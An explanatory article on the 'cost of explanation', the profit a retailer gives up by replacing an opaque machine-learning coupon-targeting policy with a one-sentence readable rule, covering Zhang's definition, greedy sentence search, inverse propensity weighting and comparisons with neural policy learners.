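# The cost of explanation: how much performance a readable AI policy gives up

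## What the cost of explanation measures

The cost of explanation is the profit a firm gives up when it replaces the best decision rule it could find with the best rule that a person can read in full. Walter W. Zhang, a professor at the Wharton School, devised the measure for firms that use machine learning to decide which customers get a discount, and that may have to justify those decisions to the customers or a regulator. Anyone who has to answer for a model's decisions can also ask how much worse those decisions would be if people had to be able to follow the model.

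*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) begins with two customers at a shop's till, only one of whom has a 20%-off promotion. The other wants to know why. The clerk can hardly tell her that leaving her out maximised the shop's expected profit, even if that is the whole reason, but she may feel slighted if she gets no answer she can understand. She may also want to know the criteria so that she can get the discount next time.

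### Readable and opaque policies

A policy is a rule that maps what the shop knows about a customer to an action. Suppose the discount is a coupon sent by post, so the action is either to mail it or not. One policy, Zhang's running example, is to mail the coupon to customers who live in Chicago and have not bought anything in the last thirty days. If both customers at the till live in Chicago, and the one without a coupon bought a kettle last week, the clerk can tell her exactly why she did not get a coupon and what would have changed the outcome.

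This policy is readable because people can follow its full statement, and that statement is the entire rule. Zhang calls such policies "comprehensible" and requires each to fit in one sentence. Each yes-or-no condition in the sentence is a clause, so the Chicago policy has two clauses.

Now suppose the shop feeds each customer's whole purchase history into a neural network, a model made of many thousands of adjustable numbers, and the network returns a decision to mail or not to mail. Even if the staff printed out every number in the network, they couldn't say how the kettle affected the decision. Such a policy is called opaque, or a black box. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that computer scientists also use "black box" for a formula that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a simple secret formula may lose its owner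 licence fees, but it doesn't change the formula's decisions. The cost of explanation concerns policies that are too complicated to follow even when nothing about them is secret.

A shop with an opaque policy could still explain a decision to a customer by fitting a second, simpler model to the network's decisions. The shop could then read a reason off the simpler model, perhaps that recent buyers rarely get coupons. Rudin argues that this kind of explanation, called post hoc, must be wrong in some cases, because if the simple model always matched the network, the shop wouldn't need the network. If the two models agree for 90% of customers, the simple one misdescribes the network's decision for the other 10%, and the clerk can't tell which group a customer is in. The explanation can be wrong even when the models agree, because they can reach the same decision from different facts. For example,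 if recent buyers mostly live in the suburbs, the explanation might cite a customer's address even though the network never used addresses.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) notes in its review of the field that post hoc explanations have the advantage of leaving the original model's accuracy unchanged, because the model stays in place. Their drawbacks are therefore separate from the cost of explanation that Zhang measures, which is the performance the shop loses by giving up the opaque policy altogether.

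### The definition, and why both sides need optimising

Write Π for the profit a policy would earn per customer, on average. Then

cost of explanation = Π(best opaque policy) − Π(best readable policy).

In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang described this as taking the legal demand for explainable decisions literally, by replacing the complicated model with one plain sentence and calculating the economic effect. The measure dates from Zhang's June 2024 University of Chicago dissertation, also titled *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*. The dissertation and a draft Zhang circulated that July both put the cost at 22 cents per customer, or 7% of the opaque policy's profit. The December 2025 paper puts it at 23 cents, or 7.5%.

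The cost of explanation is the gap between the best opaque policy and the best readable one, so a weak policy on either side distorts the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best opaque policy a shop could find would earn $5.00 per customer and the best readable one $4.70, so the true cost is 30 cents. An analyst in a hurry writes down a plausible rule, such as a coupon for everyone in Chicago, which earns $4.20. Readability now appears to cost 80 cents, but 50 of those cents come from not searching for a better rule. Another analyst finds the best readable policy but compares it with a mediocre neural network that earns $4.75, and reports a cost of 5 cents. If the network had earned $4.60, readability would have appeared to increase earnings by 10 cents.

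A study can easily mismeasure the cost of explanation by using a weak model on either side of the comparison. Rudin argues that it is unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate. Older methods for building readable models add conditions one at a time without searching for the best combination, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would work as well. When such a model performs badly, it is unclear whether the fault lies with readability or with the search method. For the opaque benchmark, Zhang fits several kinds of model and uses the most profitable, reasoning that a firm free to use any policy would choose that one.

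A flexible enough neural network can reproduce any rule that fits in a sentence, so in principle the cost of explanation cannot be negative. An estimate of it can still be negative, because the analyst fits both policies to a limited number of customers and the more flexible policy can pick up patterns that are only noise.

The formula does not define what counts as readable, though, so the cost of explanation depends on the standard chosen. A regulator who accepted a long list of rules would give the firm more ways to divide up its customers than one who insisted on a single sentence, and the cost would probably be lower. Zhang chose a strict standard, and therefore treats the profit of one-sentence policies as a lower bound on what readable policies in general could earn.

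### Why profit and not accuracy

Most comparisons of readable and opaque models measure how often, or by how much, each model's predictions are wrong. Zhang measures the difference in money, because a gap in accuracy has no direct economic meaning. Accuracy also has a more fundamental problem than its unit, and the way a coupon decision works shows it most clearly.

Let m be the shop's profit margin, c the cost of issuing one coupon, and β(x) the average extra sales a coupon causes among customers with characteristics x. The coupon pays for itself when m·β(x) is greater than c, or β(x) is greater than c/m. With a margin of 50% and a cost of 50 cents, the threshold is one dollar of extra sales.

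Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. If a coupon would lead a customer to spend $8.00 more and the model predicts $6.50, the $1.50 error does no harm, because the shop mails the coupon either way. If the coupon would lead a customer to spend $2.40 more, the same error lowers the estimate to 90 cents, so the shop withholds the coupon and forgoes 70 cents of profit (half of $2.40, less the 50 cents). For a customer who would spend $1.10 more, an underestimate of $1.50 also stops the coupon, but the shop loses only the 5 cents of profit it would have made.

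*Policy-Aware Sampling* (Chen, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) makes the same argument using an example with three customers and a $2 coupon. It adds that the customers who respond most strongly to an offer are often the hardest to predict, for instance because they are new or seldom buy. The largest errors may therefore occur where the most money is at stake. In that case, distance from the threshold gives little protection against a wrong decision.

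So the less accurate of two models can make the better decision, which is the central point of *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021). For the customer whose true figure is $1.10, a prediction of $5.00 is far off but leads to the right decision, mailing the coupon, while a prediction of 95 cents is almost right but leads to withholding it. *Treatment Effect Estimation for Optimal Decision-Making* proves that widely used estimators can be optimal for estimating effects and still suboptimal for decisions. Intuitively, they favour accuracy far from the threshold, where it doesn't change the decision. In *Profit-Aligned CATE Estimation*, Timoshenko and Waisman (2025) respond by fitting a model that focuses its learning near the threshold.

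The Chicago policy sorts customers into two groups without estimating how much anyone will spend. It would predict sales much less accurately than a neural network, but the decision requires only the sorting. Zhang observes in the dissertation that very different patterns of customer response lead to the same optimal policy, provided each customer stays on the same side of the threshold.

The point can also be put as a formula. Let d(x) equal 1 if a policy mails a coupon to customers with characteristics x and 0 if it does not, and let E stand for the average over all customers. Subtracting one policy's expected profit from the other's gives

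cost of explanation = E[(d_opaque(x) − d_readable(x)) · (m·β(x) − c)].

Customers whom the two policies treat alike add nothing to the sum. For each remaining customer, the sum goes up by the money at stake if the opaque policy makes the right choice, and down by that amount if the readable policy does. Two policies could therefore disagree about a large share of customers and earn nearly the same, if the coupon hardly matters for most of those customers or if the gains and losses cancel. They could also disagree about very few customers and earn quite different amounts.

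In decision theory, the regret of a policy is the gap between what it earns and what the ideal policy would earn. The ideal policy makes the best choice for every customer given what the shop knows. The cost of explanation is the regret of the readable policy minus the regret of the opaque one. Nobody knows the ideal policy, but its earnings cancel out in the subtraction, so the cost can be measured without it.

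Profit measures only what the campaign earns the firm in the short term, so it leaves out the slighted customer at the till and any fine. Zhang allows that other objectives could replace profit, such as the benefit to consumers. The cost of explanation can be calculated with any quantity that the decision-maker wants to increase and can estimate for both policies.

### Whether readability has to cost anything

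The common view is that making a policy readable reduces its performance. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a research programme that the US Defense Department's research agency began in 2017. Gunning and Aha see an "inherent tension" between how well a model performs and how well people can understand it. Their graph of the trade-off, which they call notional, ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the other way round. Zhang also expects a trade-off, because a policy with few clauses cannot tell customers apart as finely as a neural network can.

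Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. Rudin remarks that an earlier version of the same graph had no data behind it and no scale on its axes. Rudin's own claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something a person would recognise, such as age or number of past purchases. Rudin holds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once the analyst has prepared the columns with care. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decision might one day require a complete black box, but reports never having come across such a decision.

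Under the formula, the two positions are closer than they sound. The common view is correct that restricting the choice of policy cannot raise the highest attainable profit. It does not follow that the restriction lowers profit noticeably, which is the claim Rudin disputes. The disagreement has lasted partly because researchers seldom define "interpretable" in advance. *Improving Explanations* reports that the lack of an objective measure of interpretability is a large part of the case against the trade-off. Counting clauses is one such measure.

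Rudin also argues that a readable model may end up more accurate than a black box after several rounds of fitting. Analysts rarely fit a model once and stop. They look at what it has learned, find a mistake in the data or a column that means something other than they had assumed, correct it and fit the model again. A readable model makes such faults easier to spot. The formula for the cost of explanation misses this benefit because it compares two policies fitted to the same data at one moment. A neural network fitted to the corrected data would benefit too, but without a readable model the analysts might never have found the fault.

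## Building and optimising a policy that fits in one sentence

Zhang requires a readable policy to be transparent, complete and conversational. Zhang's figure for the cost of explanation depends on this definition and on a search for the most profitable policy that meets it.

### Transparent, complete and conversational

A policy is transparent if people can follow its logic as stated. The Chicago policy passes and a neural network fails.

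A policy is complete if the statement the customer hears is the whole rule the shop applies to every customer. This rules out post hoc explanations. It also rules out an accurate account of one customer's case, because it doesn't cover how the shop treats everyone else.

A policy is conversational if a clerk could say it at the till. This excludes many models that other researchers call interpretable. Rule lists and decision trees, for example, can be transparent and complete, but they quickly get too long to say aloud. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the shop tries in order until one fits the customer. In a decision tree, the answer to each yes-or-no question determines the next question. If each customer answers five questions, the tree can contain 31 different ones, because "yes" and "no" can lead to different follow-ups. The clerk could recite the five that applied to one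 customer, but that would not be the complete policy.

A five-clause sentence applies the same five clauses to everybody. Zhang proves that a tree can always reproduce a sentence if it has as many levels as the sentence has clauses. The reverse does not hold, because a two-level tree can use three different clauses, while a two-clause sentence can use only two.

### Where the five-clause limit comes from

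Zhang mostly keeps to sentences of at most five clauses, citing a review by Tim Miller for the limit. In the 2024 dissertation, Zhang named only transparency and completeness as conditions and mentioned the five-clause limit in a footnote.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. The review supports keeping explanations short, though it doesn't set a five-clause limit. People usually pick one or two causes out of many when they explain an event. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall that Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred pregnancy, which explained all three symptoms, to the combination of having stopped exercising, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Kulesza and colleagues, who tested explanations of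 song recommendations, advised designers to make explanations correct and complete without overwhelming the user. Miller points out that avoiding overwhelming the user conflicts with the other two aims.

These findings concern explanations of particular events, such as why one customer got no coupon. They don't show how long a general rule can be before people lose track of it. Miller also reports that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete account of an event's causes, which is in tension with Zhang's completeness condition. A customer who got no coupon mainly wants to know how she differs from the customer who got one. "You bought a kettle last week" answers her question, and the full policy is more than she asked for. But the full policy lets her, or a regulator, check that the shop applies the same rule to everyone.

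The five-clause limit is thus Zhang's own judgement of what a clerk can manage. The 23-cent figure comes from a three-clause sentence, so a limit of three or four clauses would not have changed it.

### Turning customer records into clauses

The retailer's data has about 150 columns describing customers' past purchases, and Zhang assumes that people can understand each one. In general, a yes-or-no column becomes a clause, such as "is a new user". A column with several categories becomes one clause per category: "has an iPhone", "has an Android", "has a flip phone".

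Each column of amounts becomes three clauses, "zero", "low" and "high". For sales in the previous November, about 97% of customers spent nothing and satisfy "zero". Among those who did spend, the median was $129.99, so customers above that figure satisfy "high" and the remaining spenders satisfy "low". This discards information, because a customer who spent $150 and one who spent $700 both satisfy "high". Narrower bands would keep more information but give the search many more clauses to try.

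A sentence can negate any clause with "not", and it joins clauses with "and", "or" or "xor" (exclusive or), which means one or the other but not both.

The kind of clause allowed matters as much as the number of clauses. Suppose the shop's policy is to mail the coupon if a neural network predicts more than a dollar of extra sales. That is one sentence with one clause, and it reproduces the network's decisions exactly. If it counted as readable, any opaque policy could be rewritten this way, and the cost of explanation would always be zero. Zhang rejects such sentences as not transparent because nobody can follow how the network arrives at its prediction.

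For the same reason, Zhang excludes most variables that analysts compute from the original columns. Deciding which ones to exclude takes some judgement, since most customers could understand a computed variable like average spending per visit.

### Counting the possible sentences

Suppose there are p variables with q clauses each. That makes pq clauses, or 2pq once their negations are included. A sentence with L clauses has L places to fill, each in 2pq ways, and L − 1 gaps between them, each of which takes one of three joining words. So

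number of sentences = 3^(L−1) × (2pq)^L.

With 50 variables and three possible clauses for each, there are 150 clauses, or 300 with negations. A three-clause sentence allows 300³ = 27 million choices of clauses and 3² = 9 choices of joining words, which gives 243 million sentences. Each further clause multiplies the total by 900, so there are about 197 trillion five-clause sentences.

The formula counts some policies more than once, because "A and B" is the same policy as "B and A". Removing the duplicates would still leave tens of millions of three-clause policies. Zhang's own data has three times as many variables, which raises the count to about 6.5 billion sentences. Zhang estimates that checking every three-clause sentence would take more than three weeks.

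### The greedy search

Zhang therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one clause at a time and never reconsiders its earlier choices. With 50 variables, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the profit of all 300 one-clause policies and keep the best.
2. Hold that clause fixed, try each of the three joining words with each of the 300 clauses (900 candidates), and keep the best.
3. Hold the two-clause sentence fixed and try another 900 candidates in the same way.

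That makes 2,100 candidates. Zhang's paper gives the formula 6(L − 1)pqL, which comes to 5,400 and does not match the steps of the algorithm. Both numbers are far smaller than 243 million, so the discrepancy hardly affects the case for the greedy search. On Zhang's data, the search finds a ten-clause sentence in about a minute.

The greedy search can miss the best sentence when two clauses are useful only together. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers fall into four equal groups according to whether they bought anything last spring and last Christmas. A coupon earns the shop 50 cents from each customer who bought in exactly one of the two seasons, and loses 50 cents on everyone else. "Bought in spring" covers one profitable group and one unprofitable group, so it earns nothing. The same is true of "bought at Christmas" and of both negations. "Bought in spring xor bought at Christmas"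 covers only the two profitable groups, and earns 25 cents per customer, averaged over all customers. If some unrelated clause earns one cent on its own, the greedy search will start with that clause and never reach the better two-clause sentence.

To limit how bad such a miss can be, Zhang borrows a theorem from Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*. They study the problem of choosing a fixed number of items to maximise some value. They prove that a greedy choice achieves at least this share of the best possible value:

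(1/α) × (1 − e^(−αγ)).

The submodularity ratio, γ, is low when items can be worth much more together than their separate contributions suggest. It is zero in the spring and Christmas example, which makes the guarantee zero too. The curvature, α, measures how much an item's contribution can shrink once other items are present. Zhang estimates γ at 0.714 and α at 1.00 for the three-clause coupon policy, and reports that the sentence found by greedy search earns at least 51.1% of what the best sentence would.

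This guarantee covers only the profit a policy adds over mailing no coupons, not the total profit. The theorem also assumes that adding an item never lowers the value, but adding a clause can lower profit, for example if "and" excludes profitable customers or "or" brings in customers who cost more than they earn. Zhang reads the estimates as a sign that the coupon problem comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, but that does not prove that the 51.1% floor holds.

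A direct comparison is more informative. For two-clause sentences an exhaustive search is feasible, so Zhang ran both methods and estimated the profit per customer:

| Search method | In sample | Out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $2.730 | $2.767 |
| Exhaustive | $2.733 | $2.684 |

On the customers used to fit the policies, the greedy search came within a third of a cent of the best possible sentence. On new customers it did 8.3 cents better than the exhaustive search, although the difference is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, overfitting could explain it. The exhaustive search compared about 2.4 million sentences, against about 3,600 for the greedy search, so it had more chances to find one that happened to fit the noise in the sample.

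Within the fitted sample, an imperfect search can only overstate the cost of explanation, because an exhaustive search finds the sentence that earns the most there. On new customers, an imperfect search can also understate the cost. With two clauses, switching to the exhaustive search would have raised the out-of-sample cost by 8.3 cents. The greedy search therefore doesn't make 23 cents an upper limit. Zhang did not run an exhaustive search for three clauses, so the difference there is unknown.

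### The winning sentence has two meanings

The three-clause sentence that won Zhang's search has the form "A and not B or C", where the clauses are:

- A: the customer bought a high number of items at Christmas over the last two years (two or more);
- B: she had high spending in spring over the last two years ($200 or more);
- C: she had low spending during last year's holiday promotion.

In English, this sentence could mean "(A and not B) or C", so that C is enough to earn a coupon, or "A and (not B or C)", so that nobody gets a coupon without A. Zhang's algorithm builds sentences from left to right, which gives the first reading, and Zhang accordingly describes the chosen customers as two separate segments. But a customer who hears the sentence at the till can't tell from the wording which reading is meant.

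Suppose a customer's only Christmas purchase in two years was a $30 kettle, bought during last year's holiday promotion, and that $30 is below the median for that promotion. She satisfies C but not A, because she bought only one item. She gets the coupon under "(A and not B) or C" but not under "A and (not B or C)". The two readings give different results exactly when a customer satisfies C but not A.

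The word "or" is also a problem, because people sometimes use it to mean "one or the other but not both". *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation* lists the cases that each joining word covers. Of the four combinations of true and false for two clauses, inclusive "or" covers three and exclusive "or" covers two, leaving out the case where both clauses are true. A customer who qualifies on both grounds might therefore conclude that she gets no coupon. "Low" is also misleading. In Zhang's construction it means some spending but less than the median, so a customer who spent nothing in last year's promotion does not count as a low spender.

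Better wording solves all of this without changing the policy or its profit. The shop could say that it mails the coupon to anyone who spent something, but less than the median, in last year's holiday promotion, and to anyone who, over the past two years, bought at least two items at Christmas but spent less than $200 in spring. Longer sentences are harder to fix, since there are 14 ways to bracket five clauses. The greedy search can also produce "(A or B) and C". Without the brackets, a reader who follows the usual convention in logic of applying "and" before "or" would take this to mean "A or (B and C)".

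### Which logical forms people find hard

Zhang measures a sentence's complexity by its number of clauses, so "A and B" counts as no simpler than "A xor B". Psychological experiments suggest that the joining words matter too. *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics* (2004) describes Jacob Feldman's 2000 study of how hard people find different categories. For example, in a set of eight objects that are big or small, yellow or red, and triangles or circles, "all the circles" is an easy category, while "small circles and big yellow objects" is harder. Feldman found that the difficulty of a category closely tracks the length of its shortest definition.

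Suppose a definition may use only "and", "or" and "not". "A and B" contains two clause mentions. "A xor B" has to become "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", which contains four. Joining a third clause with another "xor" brings the total to ten. By this measure, a three-clause sentence can be far harder than Zhang's count implies. The winning sentence needs only three mentions under either reading.

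The penalty for "xor" depends on which joining words people treat as basic, since someone who grasps "xor" directly needs only two mentions. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* notes that the choice of basic operations makes little difference for sufficiently complex categories, but coupon sentences are short, so the choice may matter for them. For categories with up to four properties, the study found that the learning effort predicted by a rule-based model correlates with that predicted by a simple neural network, so the link between logical length and difficulty is not limited to theories in which people think in rules.

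People may also simplify a rule that is too complicated for them. *Constructing concepts without feedback* cites evidence from Ashby and colleagues that participants may sort objects by a single feature even when the category depends on two. Similarly, a customer might remember only the part of Zhang's sentence about Christmas.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to coupon policies. Feldman's participants learned categories from examples, whereas a customer hears the rule in words, which is presumably easier. A more direct test would give people the winning sentence and ask which of several customers should get a coupon, but Zhang reports no such test. The difficulty of "xor" does not affect the 23-cent figure, because the greedy search could have used "xor" at each step but selected "and" and "or" instead. Banning "xor" would therefore have led to the same sentence.

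## Estimating what each policy would earn

Zhang's search compares thousands of candidate sentences by the profit each would earn, although the retailer never used any of them. In 2003, the retailer mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of about 177,000 customers and recorded how much everyone spent that December. Each customer either got the coupon or didn't, so nobody can observe how much it changed her spending.

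Random mailing gets around this problem. For any policy, the retailer will by chance have treated about half the customers as that policy would have, so an analyst can use their spending to estimate what the policy would earn.

### Counting the customers who match

Zhang uses a standard formula called inverse propensity weighting:

Π̂(d) = (1/n) · Σ [ (Wᵢ/e) · (m·Yᵢ − c) · d(xᵢ) + ((1 − Wᵢ)/(1 − e)) · m·Yᵢ · (1 − d(xᵢ)) ]

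Here Π̂(d) is the estimated profit per customer of policy d, and the other symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of customers, and Σ means adding up over all of them;
- xᵢ is what the shop knows about customer i, and d(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy would mail her a coupon and 0 if it wouldn't;
- Wᵢ is 1 if she got a coupon in the experiment and 0 if she didn't;
- e is the chance that she would get one (the "propensity"), which is 0.5 here;
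- Yᵢ is the amount she spent;
- m is the profit margin, which Zhang assumes to be 45%, and c is the cost of mailing, 37 cents, the price of posting a letter at the time.

The first half of the bracket counts customers who got a coupon and would get one under the policy, and the second half counts those who got none and would get none. Everyone else adds zero. Dividing by e or 1 − e makes up for the customers left out, so if everyone had a 50% chance of getting a coupon, each matching customer counts twice.

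Take six invented customers and two policies:

| Customer | Got a coupon | Spent | Profit | Readable policy | Opaque policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | $40 | $17.63 | mail | mail |
| 2 | yes | $0 | −$0.37 | mail | don't mail |
| 3 | yes | $0 | −$0.37 | don't mail | mail |
| 4 | no | $20 | $9.00 | mail | don't mail |
| 5 | no | $0 | $0.00 | don't mail | mail |
| 6 | no | $0 | $0.00 | don't mail | don't mail |

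The readable policy matches what happened to customers 1, 2, 5 and 6. Their profits add up to $17.26. Doubling that gives $34.52, or $5.75 for each of the six customers. The opaque policy matches customers 1, 3, 4 and 6. Their profits add up to $26.26, and doubling that gives $52.52, or $8.75 per customer. The estimated cost of explanation is $3.00 per customer.

### Right on average, but noisy

The whole $3.00 comes from customer 4. If the random mailing had included her and she had still spent $20, she would have matched the readable policy instead of the opaque one, and the estimated cost of explanation would have been −$2.88.

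Both figures are far off, but their average is 6 cents, which is her correct contribution. The coupon doesn't change what she buys, so the readable policy wastes 37 cents of postage on her, or 6 cents when spread over six customers. The same reasoning works for any customer and any mailing chance e. If the policy would mail to her, she is included with probability e and counted 1/e times when included, so she counts once on average. The average estimate over all the ways the random mailing could have turned out therefore equals the policy's true profit, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

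The estimate is unbiased only for a policy that the analyst chose without looking at these customers' spending. The best of several thousand sentences probably scored well partly by luck, so Zhang scores the policies again on customers held back from the search.

The estimates are very noisy for this retailer because few customers buy anything and those who do spend a lot. Only 3.6% bought anything that December, and the median purchase was $149.99. That is a profit of about $67.50, which counts as $135 for a policy that matches how the customer was actually treated and as nothing for one that doesn't. If the two policies treat the buyer differently, her purchase counts for only one of them. In a sample of 1,000 customers, that one purchase moves the estimated cost of explanation up or down by 13.5 cents, more than half of Zhang's 23 cents. A few customers spent over $5,000, and one such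 purchase would count as at least $4,500. Zhang drops everyone who spent more than $800, partly because these records may be errors.

One way to reduce the noise is to use a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of each customer's spending and uses the weighting only to correct the prediction's errors. Kitagawa and Tetenov's *Who Should Be Treated?* (2018) cites earlier simulations in which choosing policies by a doubly robust estimate gave better results than a version of plain weighting. Chen and colleagues propose changing the experiment itself, by sampling the customers for whom a wrong estimate would cost the firm most.

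### What has to be true of the experiment

The formula depends on three assumptions about the mailing.

Random assignment means that who got a coupon had nothing to do with what they would have spent. If the shop had mailed coupons to its keenest customers, people with coupons would have spent more anyway, and policies that mail to many people would look better than they are. Zhang checked for this by trying to predict from the purchase records who had got a coupon, and none of the roughly 150 columns was a statistically significant predictor. This check can't cover things the shop never recorded, such as income, so the analyst still has to trust that the retailer chose at random.

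Overlap means that every kind of customer had some chance of getting a coupon and some chance of not getting one. A shop that never mails coupons to people who have opted out of advertising can't learn how they would respond. Very small chances also cause trouble, because if a group had a 1% chance of a coupon, each member who got one would count a hundred times in the estimate for a policy that mails to that group.

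Zhang's third assumption is that there are no spillovers, meaning that one customer's coupon doesn't affect what another customer spends. Suppose a customer gives her coupon to a neighbour who got none. The neighbour's purchase is recorded as spending without a coupon, so the coupon looks less effective than it is. If the slighted customer at the till walks out without buying, however, people without coupons appear to spend less, and the coupon looks more effective than it is.

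Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that the people a policy will apply to respond in the same way as the people in the experiment. This is plausible for an opaque policy, which customers can't see, but less so for a readable one, because the point of a readable policy is that the shop can tell customers what it is. The mailing in the 2003 experiment followed no rule, so the data can't be used to estimate how customers react to hearing one. Some might change what they buy in order to qualify, and others might think better of a shop that explains its policy clearly. Zhang's estimate is therefore of what the winning sentence would earn if the shop didn't tell customers about it.

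Kitagawa and Tetenov also consider a milder change, in which the mix of customers shifts but customers with the same characteristics still respond the same way. An analyst can adjust for that by giving some kinds of customer more weight. Reweighting wouldn't help with a customer who holds back her spending to count as a low spender, because she would have the same record as the genuine low spenders but might respond to the coupon quite differently.

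### The 82-cent rule

The ideal policy mails a coupon whenever the extra sales it causes, β(x), exceed c/m. Because coupons were mailed at random, an analyst can estimate β(x) as the average spending of customers with characteristics x who got a coupon, minus the average spending of those with the same characteristics who didn't. With Zhang's figures, the threshold c/m is 0.37/0.45, or about 82 cents of extra sales.

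This threshold is probably too low, because the 37 cents covers only postage. A shop that accepts a $10 coupon also gives up $10. If the recorded sales are what customers paid after the discount, the formula applies the 45% margin to that lower amount and so deducts only $4.50 of the $10. If 3.6% of the people who get a coupon use it, the missing $5.50 comes to about 20 cents per coupon mailed, which is more than half the postage. The omission makes policies that mail to likely buyers look more profitable than they are. Some of this error cancels out of the cost of explanation, since both policies mail to some of those buyers.

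### Three ways to approximate the ideal policy

One way is to fit two models, one predicting what customers spend with a coupon and the other what they spend without. The analyst subtracts the second prediction from the first and mails a coupon if the difference is above 82 cents. But the models' errors can add up. If one model is a dollar too high and the other a dollar too low, the estimated effect is off by two dollars.

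Another way is to fit a single model to the effect itself and compare its estimates with the threshold. This avoids the subtraction, but the model still has to estimate an amount, even though the shop needs only a yes-or-no decision.

Policy learning skips the amounts. The analyst decides which policies to allow, estimates the profit of each with the weighting formula, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Kitagawa and Tetenov call this "empirical welfare maximization". They have in mind governments deciding who gets a benefit, where law, ethics or politics may limit the rules they can use. The method looks for the best allowed policy even if the ideal one is excluded. They illustrate it with data from an experiment on a US job-training programme.

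Zhang's search for a sentence is policy learning in this sense, with one-sentence rules as the allowed policies. The other two approaches can't produce a readable policy on their own, because the customers whose estimated effect is above 82 cents rarely form a group that a sentence can describe. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager's *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (2021) also restricts the allowed policies, and Zhang uses its method to fit a small decision tree.

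### The opaque contenders

For the opaque side of the comparison, Zhang fits four models. Three of them estimate β(x) and then apply the threshold:

- Lasso estimates the effect as a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. It is the least opaque of the four, and many researchers would call a short weighted sum interpretable, though a clerk could hardly recite one.
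- Causal Forest averages 2,000 decision trees. Each tree splits the customers into groups that differ as much as possible in how they respond to the coupon.
- Causal DNN is a neural network ("DNN" stands for deep neural network) that estimates both what a customer would spend without a coupon and how much the coupon would add. It has two layers of 30 units each.

The fourth, Policy DNN, is Zhang's own method and learns the decision directly. It has three layers of 12 units and takes in 150 columns of data, so it has only about 2,100 adjustable numbers. It earned the most on the held-back customers, so Zhang uses it as the benchmark.

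Training a neural network means changing its numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work with a yes-or-no decision. A small change to the numbers usually leaves every customer's decision as it was, so the estimated profit stays the same and gives no hint of which direction is better. In the July 2024 draft, Zhang therefore replaces the decision with a smooth stand-in:

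f(z) = (tanh(z) + 1)/2, where z = m·β̃(x) − c.

Here β̃(x) is the network's output for a customer, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The stand-in runs from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.88 when z is 1 and about 0.12 when z is −1. (The 2025 paper prints it as tanh(z + 1)/2. This must be a slip, since that function never exceeds 0.5.)

Zhang replaces d(x) with f(z) in the weighting formula and trains the network to maximize the estimated profit. The shop then mails a coupon to every customer whose f(z) is above 0.5. Only the sign of z affects this decision, so β̃(x) need not be a good estimate of the extra sales. Training tends to push β̃(x) to extreme values, because the estimated profit is highest when f(z) is close to 0 or 1.

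This technique doesn't work for readable policies. A sentence either contains a clause or doesn't, so it can't be changed in small steps. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues (2012), which uses a smooth stand-in, can't choose from a restricted set of policies.

### Is it better to learn the policy directly?

Zhang compared Policy DNN with Causal DNN on simulated customers, for whom the right decision is known. Each run used 20,000 customers for training and another 20,000 for testing. Across 1,000 runs, Policy DNN made the right decision for 72.2% of customers on average and Causal DNN for 65.8%. Policy DNN's lead shrank as Zhang added irrelevant columns to the data, and the two did about equally well with 500 of them.

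Zhang compares these figures with the 50% that random decisions would achieve, which is easy to beat. Under the formulas that generate the simulated customers, about 66% of them should get the mailing, so a shop that mailed everyone would have been right as often as Causal DNN. A five-cent mistake also lowers the share of right decisions as much as a five-dollar one. The simulation therefore gives only weak support for learning the policy directly, and Zhang cautions that it is a single example.

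The two approaches are also closer than they look. *Causal-Policy Forest for End-to-End Policy Learning* (2025) shows that estimating effects becomes policy learning if the model may answer only +1 (mail) or −1 (don't mail). Write g for the profit that a coupon would add for a customer, and a for the model's answer. The squared error is

(g − a)² = g² − 2ga + 1.

Only the middle term depends on the answer, so the answers with the smallest average squared error also earn the highest profit. A wrong answer raises the squared error in proportion to the money at stake, by 12 if a coupon would add $3 and by 0.2 if it would add 5 cents. The study uses this result to turn the causal forest into a method that learns the policy directly.

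Timoshenko and Waisman, whose method concentrates on customers near the threshold, show that the two approaches are opposite extremes of one optimisation problem. A firm can choose a point in between, giving up some profit for better estimates of the effects, which are useful when costs change. If postage rose to 50 cents, the threshold would rise to $1.11. A firm with good estimates could apply the new threshold at once, while a firm that had learned only the policy would have to fit a new one.

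They also show that some firms can recover the effects from a model they have already trained for profit. This works if the training included a bonus for staying undecided, known as entropy regularisation. Let p be the weight between 0 and 1 that the model puts on mailing, and λ the size of the bonus. The best p then satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = g/λ.

If λ is one dollar and the model converges to p = 0.73, the coupon adds about $1 of profit for that customer. At Zhang's margin and postage, that profit requires about $3.04 of extra sales. Without the bonus, p would go to 1 for every customer for whom the coupon is profitable, so it would no longer indicate the size of the gain.

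Timoshenko and Waisman tested their method only on synthetic data, and Zhang's comparison included neither that method nor the causal-policy forest. If either would earn more than Policy DNN from the retailer's customers, 23 cents understates the cost of explanation.

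## The coupon experiment and how certain its result is

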